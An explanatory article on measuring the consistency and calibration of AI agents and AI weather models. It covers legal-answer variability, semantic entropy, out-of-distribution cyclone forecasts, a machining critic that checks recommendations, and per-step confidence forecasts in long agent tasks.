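
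The agents also varied in how they worked from run to run. On GAIA, they scored 0.71 to 0.90 for using a similar mix of actions and 0.53 to 0.79 for taking those actions in a similar order. An auditor who learned an agent's routine from one run would often find a different sequence in the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

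The team also asked agents how sure they were after each task, which could spare an overseer repeated runs, but the answers were only sometimes useful. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. But the most accurate agent on GAIA was the worst at distinguishing its successes from its failures, with an AUROC of 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5, though it made so few errors that this figure is imprecise. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.57 on τ-bench. On that benchmark, for most models, keeping only the tasks with the highest stated confidence gave no better results than keeping tasks at random. These agents could often estimate how many tasks they failed, but not which ones.

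### The same legal question, asked a thousand times

Law is a harder test because legal answers include reasons as well as a result. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) is a researcher's own account of about 12,000 tests on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researcher ran each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the output as uniform as possible. Answers with the same meaning, such as "No" and "Unenforceable", counted as the same.

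The best model on complex tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, was consistent in both reasoning and outcome 57% of the time. The article gives no formula for this percentage, so its meaning is somewhat unclear. If 57% is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, the other 43% gave a different one. If it is the share of pairs of runs that matched, and there were only two possible answers, the more common answer appeared in about 69% of runs. In either case, a lawyer who ran the question once would have a substantial chance of getting a less common answer.

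Consistency depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis (applying principles to new facts) | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Legal research (finding and citing authorities) | below 26% | 21–75% |

The ranges cover the four models. The simpler versions had fewer and shorter subtasks, so breaking a long request into parts should help. But some of the gap between the rows reflects the form of the answer as well as the difficulty of the law, because a model's answer can change in only a few ways on a multiple-choice question and in thousands of ways on a research task.

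All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, a September 2026 study of legal documents, reports that OpenAI's much newer Astra gave the same label every time on 28 of 30 items, though six of those 28 labels were wrong. Labelling is a narrower job than legal analysis, so this does not show that newer models would also be consistent on the complex tasks, but it does show that inconsistency is no longer a safe assumption on simple ones.

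### Grouping answers by meaning

An agent can measure its own variation before it commits to an answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described one way of doing this, which they call semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. The agent samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. A language model can do the grouping by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. The agent then computes the entropy of the groups:

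$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a law firm's agent answers ten times whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. Seven answers mean "no" and three mean "yes", so the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. If all ten meant "no", the entropy would be 0. Without the grouping, ten differently worded versions of "no" would count as ten different answers and give 3.3 bits, wrongly indicating high uncertainty.

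The entropy depends on which answers the agent treats as having the same meaning. Suppose four of the seven "no" answers rest on the clause's length and three on a missing signature. If the agent groups answers by reason as well as result, it has three groups and the entropy is 1.57 bits. Grouping by result alone gives 0.88 bits, which is the relevant figure for a client who only wants to know whether to sign, while a lawyer who must argue the case needs the 1.57 figure.

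An agent cannot cancel a customer's flight five times to see whether it would make the same choice each time, so it has to sample its proposed actions before carrying any out, or practise in a copy of the system. It should also restart the whole task for each sample. If it only rewrites the last step, every sample uses the same early search results, and the answers will agree even if a fresh start would have led to a different one.

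An agent's results can also vary with the wording of the request. When Rabanser and colleagues rewrote GAIA's tasks with typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing, the agent with the best overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy. Ten samples of one wording would not reveal this, so some should use a reworded request.

A few samples can also miss a real disagreement. If an agent gives a minority answer 20% of the time, five samples will all agree about a third of the time. It takes 14 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Running a short question 14 times costs little, but running an hour-long task 14 times may cost more than having a person check the result.

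Repeated runs can also improve the answer if the agent takes the majority view. With an 80% success rate on each run and independent errors, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time. But if there are only two possible answers and the agent is usually wrong, voting makes the result worse. With a 40% success rate, the majority of five runs is right only 32% of the time.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an agent that is consistently wrong. It is calculated from how often each answer occurs, not from whether the answer is true, so ten copies of the same mistake score 0. An agent might repeat a mistake because its training data contained a common error, it reads the same outdated manual on every run, or it misunderstands the instruction the same way each time.

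Astra was wrong at least once on eight of the 30 items. A flag based on disagreement between runs would have marked the two items on which its labels varied and missed the six on which it was wrong every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that as models become more consistent, disagreement will catch a smaller share of their errors. Agreement across all ten runs therefore shows that the agent is consistent but is poor evidence that it is right, and a flag that reports such agreement should also state what outside evidence supports the answer.

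Disagreement between runs also doesn't reliably identify hard questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 repeatedly answered 500 hard legal questions about which of two parties should win. They gave inconsistent answers to 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions, respectively. If the difficulty of the law had caused most of the inconsistency, it should have appeared on largely the same questions for each model. All three models were inconsistent on only 24 questions, compared with 11.5 expected by chance. The instability seems to depend more on the model than on the question, so a steady answer from one model is weak evidence that the law is clear.

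### When the same decision turns out differently

Mixed results in the world need a different analysis. Suppose an agent at a plant recommended the standard seal for 40 pumps, with the same reasoning each time, and a year later 28 of the seals have held and 12 have leaked. If the agent recommends the standard seal for the next pump in ten runs out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0 despite the 30% leak rate. We learn nothing about the leaks by sampling the agent again, because its decision never varied.

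The plant then discovers that it bought seals from two suppliers, which nobody had recorded.

| Supplier | Seals | Held | Share that held | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 28 | 26 | 93% | 0.066 |
| Eastern | 12 | 2 | 17% | 0.139 |
| Both | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.210 |

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the chances are even. A standard rule splits the total variance into the average variance within the groups and the variance between them:

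$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{0.210} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid S)]}_{0.088} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S])}_{0.122}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the seal held and 0 if it leaked, and $S$ is the supplier. The within-group term is the average of 0.066 and 0.139, weighted by the number of seals. The between-group term is 0.122 of the total 0.210, so the supplier accounts for about 58% of the variance. The other 42% may be due to chance or to an unrecorded factor, such as which fitter installed the seal.

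#### If the overseer finds a factor

The overseer should first ask whether the pattern could be luck. If supplier made no difference, the chance that at least 10 of the 12 leaks would fall among Eastern's 12 seals is about 1 in 220,000, so luck is not a serious explanation here. Weaker patterns are easier to get by luck. If only six of the leaks had come from Eastern's seals, a split at least that uneven would occur by luck about 8% of the time. An overseer who checked 20 irrelevant factors, each dividing the seals 28 to 12, would find at least one such split about 80% of the time. An agent that searches its records automatically can check hundreds of factors, so it should report how many it tried along with the one it found.

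A factor can also be linked to an outcome without causing it. Perhaps the plant used Eastern's seals only in winter, and the cold ruined them. The overseer can check by fitting a few seals from each supplier in the same month. Until then, it is reasonable to stop buying from Eastern, since doing so does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

Once the plant records the supplier, the agent should stop quoting 70%. Northern's seals have a good record over 28 cases. Eastern's record is bad but short. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 12 is 5% to 45%, so the agent should flag the evidence on Eastern as thin.

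Suppose a leak costs $20,000, and a premium seal that never leaks costs $4,000 more than a standard one. At a 30% leak rate, the expected loss on a standard seal is $6,000, so the plant should buy the premium seal every time. Once the overseer knows that a standard seal came from Northern, the expected loss is about $1,400, so the plant can keep using it and save about $2,600 per pump.

#### If no factor turns up

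The overseer should then plan for a 30% failure rate. In this example that means buying the premium seal. Elsewhere it could mean keeping a spare pump ready, inspecting more often, or choosing the option that is easiest to reverse. As with the sourdough, more records of the same kind would not help much, so plant staff should start recording the factors they suspect, such as temperature at installation.

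Supervisors should also avoid correcting the agent for bad luck. With a 30% leak rate, two given seals will both leak 9% of the time, and in a plant with 40 pumps this will happen often. A supervisor who changes the agent's reasoning after each leak is responding to noise and may cause the agent to abandon a good rule. The supervisor should judge the decision by what the agent could have known at the time and by the record over many cases.

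An agent that has done both checks could report: "In ten runs I recommended the standard seal ten times. Of 40 earlier seals chosen for the same reasons, 12 leaked, and nothing I found in the records explains which ones." The overseer would then have good reason to ask the maintenance crew what the records leave out, instead of running the agent again. If the ten runs had split six to four, the overseer would need to read the agent's arguments for each recommendation before looking at the pumps.

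The records may mix the two kinds of variation. If the agent chose the standard seal for some pumps and the premium seal for similar ones, for different reasons, the outcomes will differ partly because the decisions did. The agent should compare outcomes only among cases with the same decision and reasoning, which is why van Schalkwyk wants the reasoning in the record.

### When variation is useful

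Users sometimes want an agent's answers to vary. A person who asks for ten names for a café wants ten different names, and an agent that tries several routes to a solution may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say that whoever deploys the agent can give consistency less weight, or leave out the measures that don't suit the work. They add that a person who reviews the output will usually catch a bad suggestion before it does harm, a check that is missing when an agent acts on its own.

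This seems right, but the case is harder when the answers vary on a question that is meant to have one answer. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. A lawyer who sees only one of the answers may tell the client that the law is settled, without learning that the case is arguable or getting a draft of the other side's argument. In a case like this, the agent should report the disagreement, with the best argument on each side, and leave the choice to the lawyer.

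The underlying information should not vary. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this distinction for questions about company policy and personal finance, where an assistant may adapt its tone to the person but should give everyone the same core facts. Two employees who ask how many days of leave they have left should get the same rule, even if the answers are phrased differently.

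Making a model more consistent can make its errors harder to detect, however. If developers train a model to give the same answer every time, it may become consistently wrong as easily as consistently right on questions where its answers used to vary. Its consistency score will then rise, but repeated sampling will no longer reveal which of those questions it is unsure about. Developers who train for consistency should therefore also count the errors that the model now makes every time, as *Same Scores, Different Decisions* did for Astra.

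## AI weather models and storms beyond their records

Weather forecasters have long run the same forecast many times to see how much the results vary. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, so a forecasting centre starts its model from dozens of slightly different versions of today's weather. Forecasters call the resulting set an ensemble and each forecast in it a member. They can be fairly sure where a storm will land if 45 of 50 members bring it ashore near the same town, but not if the members scatter along 800 kilometres of coast. The spread of the members therefore gives every forecast an uncertainty flag.

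AI weather models only make forecasts, so they are not agents, but an agent that routes ships or schedules outdoor repairs might rely on one. Weather also allows unusually good tests of changed conditions, because the record covers decades, outcomes are known within days, and researchers can remove the strongest storms from a model's training data and then see how well it forecasts one.

### Learned forecasts and calculated forecasts

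Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce its error, and repeats this over the whole record. FourCastNet, one of the first such models, has the form

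$$x(t+\Delta t) = M(x(t);\theta)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the global state of the atmosphere, described by 20 variables, $\Delta t$ is six hours, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. For a five-day forecast the model runs 20 times, with each run after the first starting from the previous output. The years 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 six-hourly states, and very few include the most violent storms.

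A physics-based model instead calculates the next state from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. One consequence of these equations is a balance that holds approximately in a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon), above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

$Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ is the speed of the circling wind, $g$ is gravity and $f$ depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The surface of equal pressure dips towards the centre, and a faster wind needs a steeper dip. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 30 metres per second needs a slope of about 2 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 60 metres per second needs about 7.6. The same law holds at both speeds, so a physics-based model can produce a storm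 stronger than any on record. Such models are still imperfect because they use simplified formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than their grid.

AI weather models are attractive because they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models and often forecast more accurately on average. It is unclear whether they have learned something like the underlying physical law from weaker storms, or only what past storms looked like.

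### A model that never saw a strong cyclone

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team trained FourCastNet on five versions of the record. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm gets stronger. The first version was complete. The second left out every state with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step scale, and a quarter of the data. The third was a control that left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. The fourth lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic.

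The researchers trained five networks on each of the five versions of the record and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. They ran each network from 51 starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

The clearest example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Almost all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the complete record reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late, and the control did about as well. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted at first that Lee would weaken, and in all 255 of their forecasts the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which would be a moderate Category 3 storm. The result was similar over all 20 cyclones. Even when the team started the forecast after a storm's pressure had fallen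 below 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data.

Neither the ensemble nor the usual scores revealed the failure. A few ensemble members reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and Category 1 and 2 storms.

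The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better in that ocean. They predicted that every test storm would intensify, and for three of 13 Western Pacific storms they matched the networks trained on the complete record. The training data also contained many strong storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms further from the equator draw theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

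The experiment covers one fairly old model, FourCastNet, and one kind of weather. The team chose FourCastNet because each network takes only about a week to train on four processors. They conjecture that newer models share the limitation because those models learn in the same way.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, covered more models and kinds of weather without retraining anything. For every grid cell and calendar month, they found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values that broke those records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were fewer independent events than records, since one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

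Across all weather, most of the AI models beat HRES, the main high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). On record-breaking events, however, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost every forecast length. The AI models underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near each location's old maximum. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by far less.

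Testing only on events that turned out to be extreme favours a model that forecasts extremes too often. The team therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. All the AI models they tested give a single forecast, and training to reduce average error pushes that forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. This smoothing may explain some of the heat and wind the models underpredicted.

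### Rain that Dubai had never had

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimetres. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, and that GraphCast forecast more than 40 millimetres eight days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

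A model could forecast rain heavier than any in its Dubai training data by extrapolating from weaker rain there, or by using what it learned from equally heavy rain elsewhere, which the team call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same physical type in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. Experiments with modified training data, and an analysis of which regions influence the Dubai forecast, supported translocation, and the team found no evidence of extrapolation. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have been the decisive test, because it was too expensive.

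This fits the earlier result for cyclones in a single ocean, and it shows that a local record can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. But Zhang and colleagues defined their records locally, and the AI models still did worse than HRES, so similar events elsewhere don't always make up for a gap in the local data.

### Newer models on 178 cyclones

The strongest evidence for AI ensembles comes from *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026). They compared three AI models designed to produce many different forecasts (Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3) with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The test covered 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

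To score location, the team turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability fell where the storm actually was. FGN beat IFS-ENS on this measure for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the team could score. They left out the other 12 because at least one model had too few members with a recognisable storm. This could have distorted the comparison, but across all 53 storms FGN also produced the storm in more of its members, 79% against 66% for IFS-ENS.

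FGN and GenCast still forecast peak winds that were too weak, especially in the first days of the forecast. Their ensemble spread was also too narrow in 2025. With 49 members, the true wind should be stronger than every member about 2% of the time and weaker than every member another 2%, but it fell outside the ensemble more often than that. The spread of IFS-ENS was too wide at short and medium range. An emergency planner could reasonably trust FGN's forecast of a storm's track more than its forecast of wind speed, so a useful flag should refer to one quantity at a time.

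The models' winds are too weak partly because their training data, ERA5, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. GenCast and FGN were trained further on ECMWF's operational data, which has stronger winds, but their storms stayed close to ERA5's. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* suggests that better data can help. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later.

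These results show real progress with cyclones in general, but they don't overturn the experiment on the missing Category 5 storms, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. A closer test comes from StormGen, a model of rainfall over southeast Texas that Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then gave the model the first hours of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and peak intensity. The team had also instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, so the test shows that a model can generate storms beyond its training data on request, but not whether it would have predicted one without that instruction.

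### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

An ensemble's spread reflects only the differences between its members. The members of an AI ensemble start from different weather, but the networks that produce their forecasts all learned from the same record. If those networks have learned that cyclones stop strengthening at about 980 hPa, the cyclone in every member will stop there, and the spread will be narrow for storms that exceed the record.

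Adding more networks may not help. Sun and colleagues combined five separately trained networks in each ensemble, and those trained without strong cyclones all made the same mistake. Similarly, Young's eight small networks all gave the same hedged answer. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models from different developers tended to err on the same events, possibly because they share training data. Agreement between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and HRES.

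Adding more members has a limited effect too. Suppose a storm's wind will peak at 70 metres per second, and a model trained without any such storm produces members whose peak winds are normally distributed, with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance that at least one member reaches 70 is about 7% with 50 members and about 74% with 1,000, but the larger ensemble will still put the probability of the event at only about 0.1%. The WeatherNext Cyclones results include an improvement of this kind, with 1,000 members capturing rare events better than 50.

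Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of simulated climate and ran it 50,000 times. Its estimates of how often week-long heatwaves occur were wrong even for those that return about once every ten years. The team then used the AI model only to judge which of 400 physics-based simulations were heading towards a heatwave, so that they could copy those and drop others. This gave accurate frequencies even for the rarest heatwaves they could check, with far less computation than running the physics-based model alone.

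AI ensembles also have a defect unrelated to rare events. In a physics-based model, even a tiny difference in the starting weather grows quickly because small disturbances feed larger ones, which is known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI models lack this effect. AI and physics-based ensembles spread out similarly when the starting differences are large, but when the differences are tiny, the AI ensembles spread far too little. The team trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They also show that a model with a more realistic spread can have a shorter useful forecast range. A version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps spreads more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.

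Statistical corrections based on past errors don't provide the missing warning, because they assume that new cases resemble old ones. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error guarantees to predictions, makes the same assumption. The warning has to come from another source of information, and the right source depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of changed conditions

#### Values outside the recorded range

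The simplest way to flag thin evidence is to compare the current case with the most extreme values in the training data. A program could do this without using the model. It would have flagged Hurricane Lee for the networks trained without strong cyclones, because the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa and their training data contained no tropical pressure that low.

The result depends on which past cases the program uses for comparison:

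| Compare the storm with | Hurricane Lee, networks without strong cyclones (forecast failed) | Dubai rain, GraphCast and AIFS (forecast succeeded) |
|---|---|---|
| Past weather in the same region | Outside the range, correct warning | Outside the range, false alarm |
| All past weather anywhere | Inside the range, missed failure | Inside the range, correctly no warning |
| Past storms of the same physical type anywhere | Outside the range, correct warning | Inside the range, correctly no warning |

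Comparing storms by physical type works best in these two cases, but it would have missed FuXi's underestimate in Dubai. Someone also has to decide which storms are of the same type, just as a maintenance agent needs a rule for which bearings are similar.

The check should also cover combinations of values. The wind and humidity around Dubai were each high but within the local range. The amount of moisture they carried northwards together had no precedent there.

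A program that checks only the AI model's own forecast will miss many records, because the AI models predict too few of them. HRES, a physics-based model, predicted about the right number. A forecasting centre that runs both could flag any case where the physics-based forecast goes outside the range of the AI model's training data, even if every member of the AI ensemble stays inside it.

#### A hard physical limit

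Sometimes a system crosses a threshold and behaves differently even though each value is familiar. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure is low. A pump with an absolute inlet pressure of 40 kilopascals runs normally with water at 20°C, but at 80°C the water boils at the inlet, and the collapsing bubbles damage the pump. The plant's records may contain many cases at 40 kilopascals and many at 80°C, but none with both.

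A check against the recorded range may find nothing unusual here. The warning sign is how close conditions are to a limit set by physics or the manufacturer's rating, which in this example is the boiling pressure of water at 80°C, about 47 kilopascals. The agent needs to know the limit and measure every quantity it depends on. Heatwaves have a similar threshold, because evaporation from soil cools the air, and temperatures can climb faster once the soil has dried out. The AI model that Lancelin and colleagues trained had only atmospheric variables, which could not show how close the soil was to that point.

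#### Altered equipment or surroundings

New equipment can change the result even though every reading looks normal, as the bakery's thermostat did. The best signal is a record of the change itself, such as a service log. ECMWF publishes a record of changes to its forecasting system, and Chalumeau and colleagues used it to show that IFS-ENS went through several versions during their test. A June 2023 upgrade halved its grid spacing from 18 to 9 kilometres, so errors from before that date are a poor guide to later ones.

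If nobody logged the change, a run of errors in the same direction can reveal it. Suppose a station's temperature forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and someone moves the thermometer to a spot that is 1°C warmer. If the errors on different days are independent, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 0.5°C, so the shift becomes noticeable after about nine days. This works for daily temperatures because the forecasts can be checked every day. A plant that replaces its bearings early may wait years for nine comparable outcomes.

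### A check placed outside the model

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system with some of these signals built in. MAKA recommends corrections to a cutting tool's settings to account for slight differences between finished titanium rotor blades and their design. A language model interprets the engineer's request, but fixed programs must produce every important number. Another part of the system retrieves rules from technical papers on machining.

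A separate component, the critic, checks each recommendation before a person sees it. The answer must fit the request, every number must come from a recorded calculation, every cited rule must have a source, and the action must be physically plausible and within safety bounds. The critic can accept the recommendation, return it for revision or escalate it to a person, and it must escalate after a fixed number of failed attempts. The person then sees the proposal, the checks it failed and what minimum extra information would settle the matter. This comes close to a flag, since the person learns the specific problem and what evidence would resolve it.

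To find a correction, MAKA predicts how far blade number $n$ will deviate from the design at each measured spot:

$$\hat s(n) = p + c + b\,(n-1)$$

Here $p$ is the error that a simulation of the machine predicts, $c$ is a constant remainder, and $b$ is the drift from one blade to the next, a stand-in for tool wear. The system also measures how widely the blades scatter around this line. If the scatter at some spot is 0.003 inches and the predicted deviation is only 0.002, a correction there would mostly respond to noise, so the critic can flag the varying outcomes and ask for caution or for a person's judgement.

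The team estimated these terms from scans of 16 blades. If the deviation at one spot grows by 0.0005 inches per blade, drift accounts for 0.008 inches by the seventeenth blade. Because the tool tilts by 25 degrees, MAKA would convert a correction of that size into changes of about 0.0073 inches in the tool's length setting and 0.0034 inches in its radius setting. The critic would then compare both changes with their limits. If the language model confused units and proposed 0.2 inches instead of 0.2 millimetres, the critic would block the correction.

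In tests of carrying out sequences of calculations, MAKA's success rate was up to 87.5 percentage points higher than that of a single language model with the same tools. In simulation, its corrections reduced the predicted deviation from around 0.01 inches to about 0.001 over most of the blade. Those are large improvements, but the smaller deviation is a prediction, and neither figure measures how often the critic stops a bad recommendation. The team also deliberately made the system worse at assigning tasks, then compared runs with and without the critic. That comparison tests whether the critic repairs the system's own mistakes, which is easier than noticing that the workshop has changed.

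### What plausibility checks miss

A plausible recommendation can be wrong. Suppose a technician fits a new cutter after the sixteenth blade. This removes the wear, but MAKA's trend line still predicts 0.008 inches of drift. The earlier blades lie exactly on the line, so the measured scatter is zero. If the limit on each setting is 0.010 inches, the critic accepts the correction because it is small and well sourced and shows no sign of instability. The next blade is then off by 0.008 inches.

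The critic also checks that a rule has a source, but this doesn't establish that the rule applies. Several papers behind MAKA's rules are about turning titanium on a lathe, where the workpiece spins, while the rotor blades are milled with a spinning cutter. The same simulation environment supplies the predicted machine error and tests the correction, so the test could miss an error caused by a fault in the simulation.

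It is hard to find a physical check that separates good AI weather forecasts from bad ones. Sun and colleagues tested whether forecasts obeyed the balance between wind and pressure described earlier. Near the storm's centre, the networks trained on the complete record, which forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, broke the balance about as badly as the networks that failed. A critic that enforced the balance would have rejected both. Chalumeau and colleagues tested only whether stronger winds went with lower pressure, a looser requirement. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's own data, although the forecast winds were too weak. A critic that checked only this relationship would have accepted the weak storms. A Category 3 storm is physically possible, so no law of physics rules out forecasting one when a Category 5 storm is coming.

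MAKA could detect the new cutter if the workshop linked its tool-change log to the critic. The critic could then withhold the drift correction until someone had scanned the first blade made with that cutter.

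## Agents asked how sure they are in the course of a long task

The warning signs in the weather and machining cases came from outside the model. An overseer can also ask the agent at every step how sure it is. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, did this with four models in tasks of up to 50 steps.

### Forecasts at every step

In the first of three experiments, an agent answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could look up an article or give its final answer. With each action it reported how confident it was in that action and how likely its final answer was to be right. The team ran the agent on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and then repeated the questions with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

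The second experiment joined four unrelated maths or trivia questions into a chain, which succeeded only if all four answers were right. The third used ALFWorld, a simulated house in which an agent does chores, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away, in at most 50 steps. Two small open models made the attempts, 512 by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps from any position, so the team could count a step as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan.

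To score the forecasts, the team defined the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. A trajectory is one complete run, and a checkpoint is a step at which the agent makes a forecast. The method sorts all forecasts into ten bins by size and compares each bin's average forecast with the share of its checkpoints that belong to successful runs:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,s_m - \bar f_m\,\bigr|$$

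Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\bar f_m$ is their average and $s_m$ is the share that came true. If an agent says 80% at 100 checkpoints and 55 of them are from successful runs, that bin has a gap of 0.25. The measure compares each forecast with the final result, so nobody has to judge the steps in between.

The team also built a baseline that uses only the step number and the step limit, not the task or the agent's actions so far. It fits a smooth curve to the outcomes of other runs to estimate how often a run that has reached, say, step 10 goes on to succeed, and gives that estimate to every run at step 10.

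### The agent against the step counter

| Model and task | TC-ECE, agent's forecast | TC-ECE, step number only | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, step number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the agent's forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did but were worse calibrated. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number did clearly better on both measures. Failing runs there tend to continue to the step limit, while successful ones finish early. The easiest chore type took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 13.5%.

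Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were so short and alike that the step number ranked them no better than guessing (AUROC 0.495). The model's forecasts ranked them better, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice that of the older Qwen model, even though Gemini answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%).

The step counter's high AUROC on ALFWorld overstates its usefulness to an overseer. The score comes from ranking early checkpoints above late ones, but the counter gives the same figure to every run at step 10, so an overseer cannot use it to choose which of those runs to inspect. Comparing checkpoints from different steps probably also explains why Llama scored below 0.5. Its average forecast rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to more than 80% in the last ten, when most of the remaining runs were failing. Llama's forecasts could still contain some information about which of two runs at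 the same step will succeed, but Lin and colleagues do not report AUROC separately for each step, which would test this.

They tried to correct the forecasts with a method that changes the figures but keeps their order. Llama's TC-ECE fell from 0.650 to almost 0, but the corrected forecast was close to a constant 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. Like the 60% forecast for every batch of bread, it doesn't help anyone choose which runs to inspect.

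### Overconfidence hidden by the average

TC-ECE pools early and late checkpoints, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and gives itself a 60% chance of success at every checkpoint. All 100 runs reach the early checkpoint, and 50 of them succeed before the late one. The other 50 reach the late checkpoint, and 20 of them succeed. The true success rate is therefore 70% at the early checkpoint and 40% at the late one. Of the 150 checkpoints, 90 belong to successful runs. That is 60%, the same as the agent's stated confidence, so the TC-ECE is 0.

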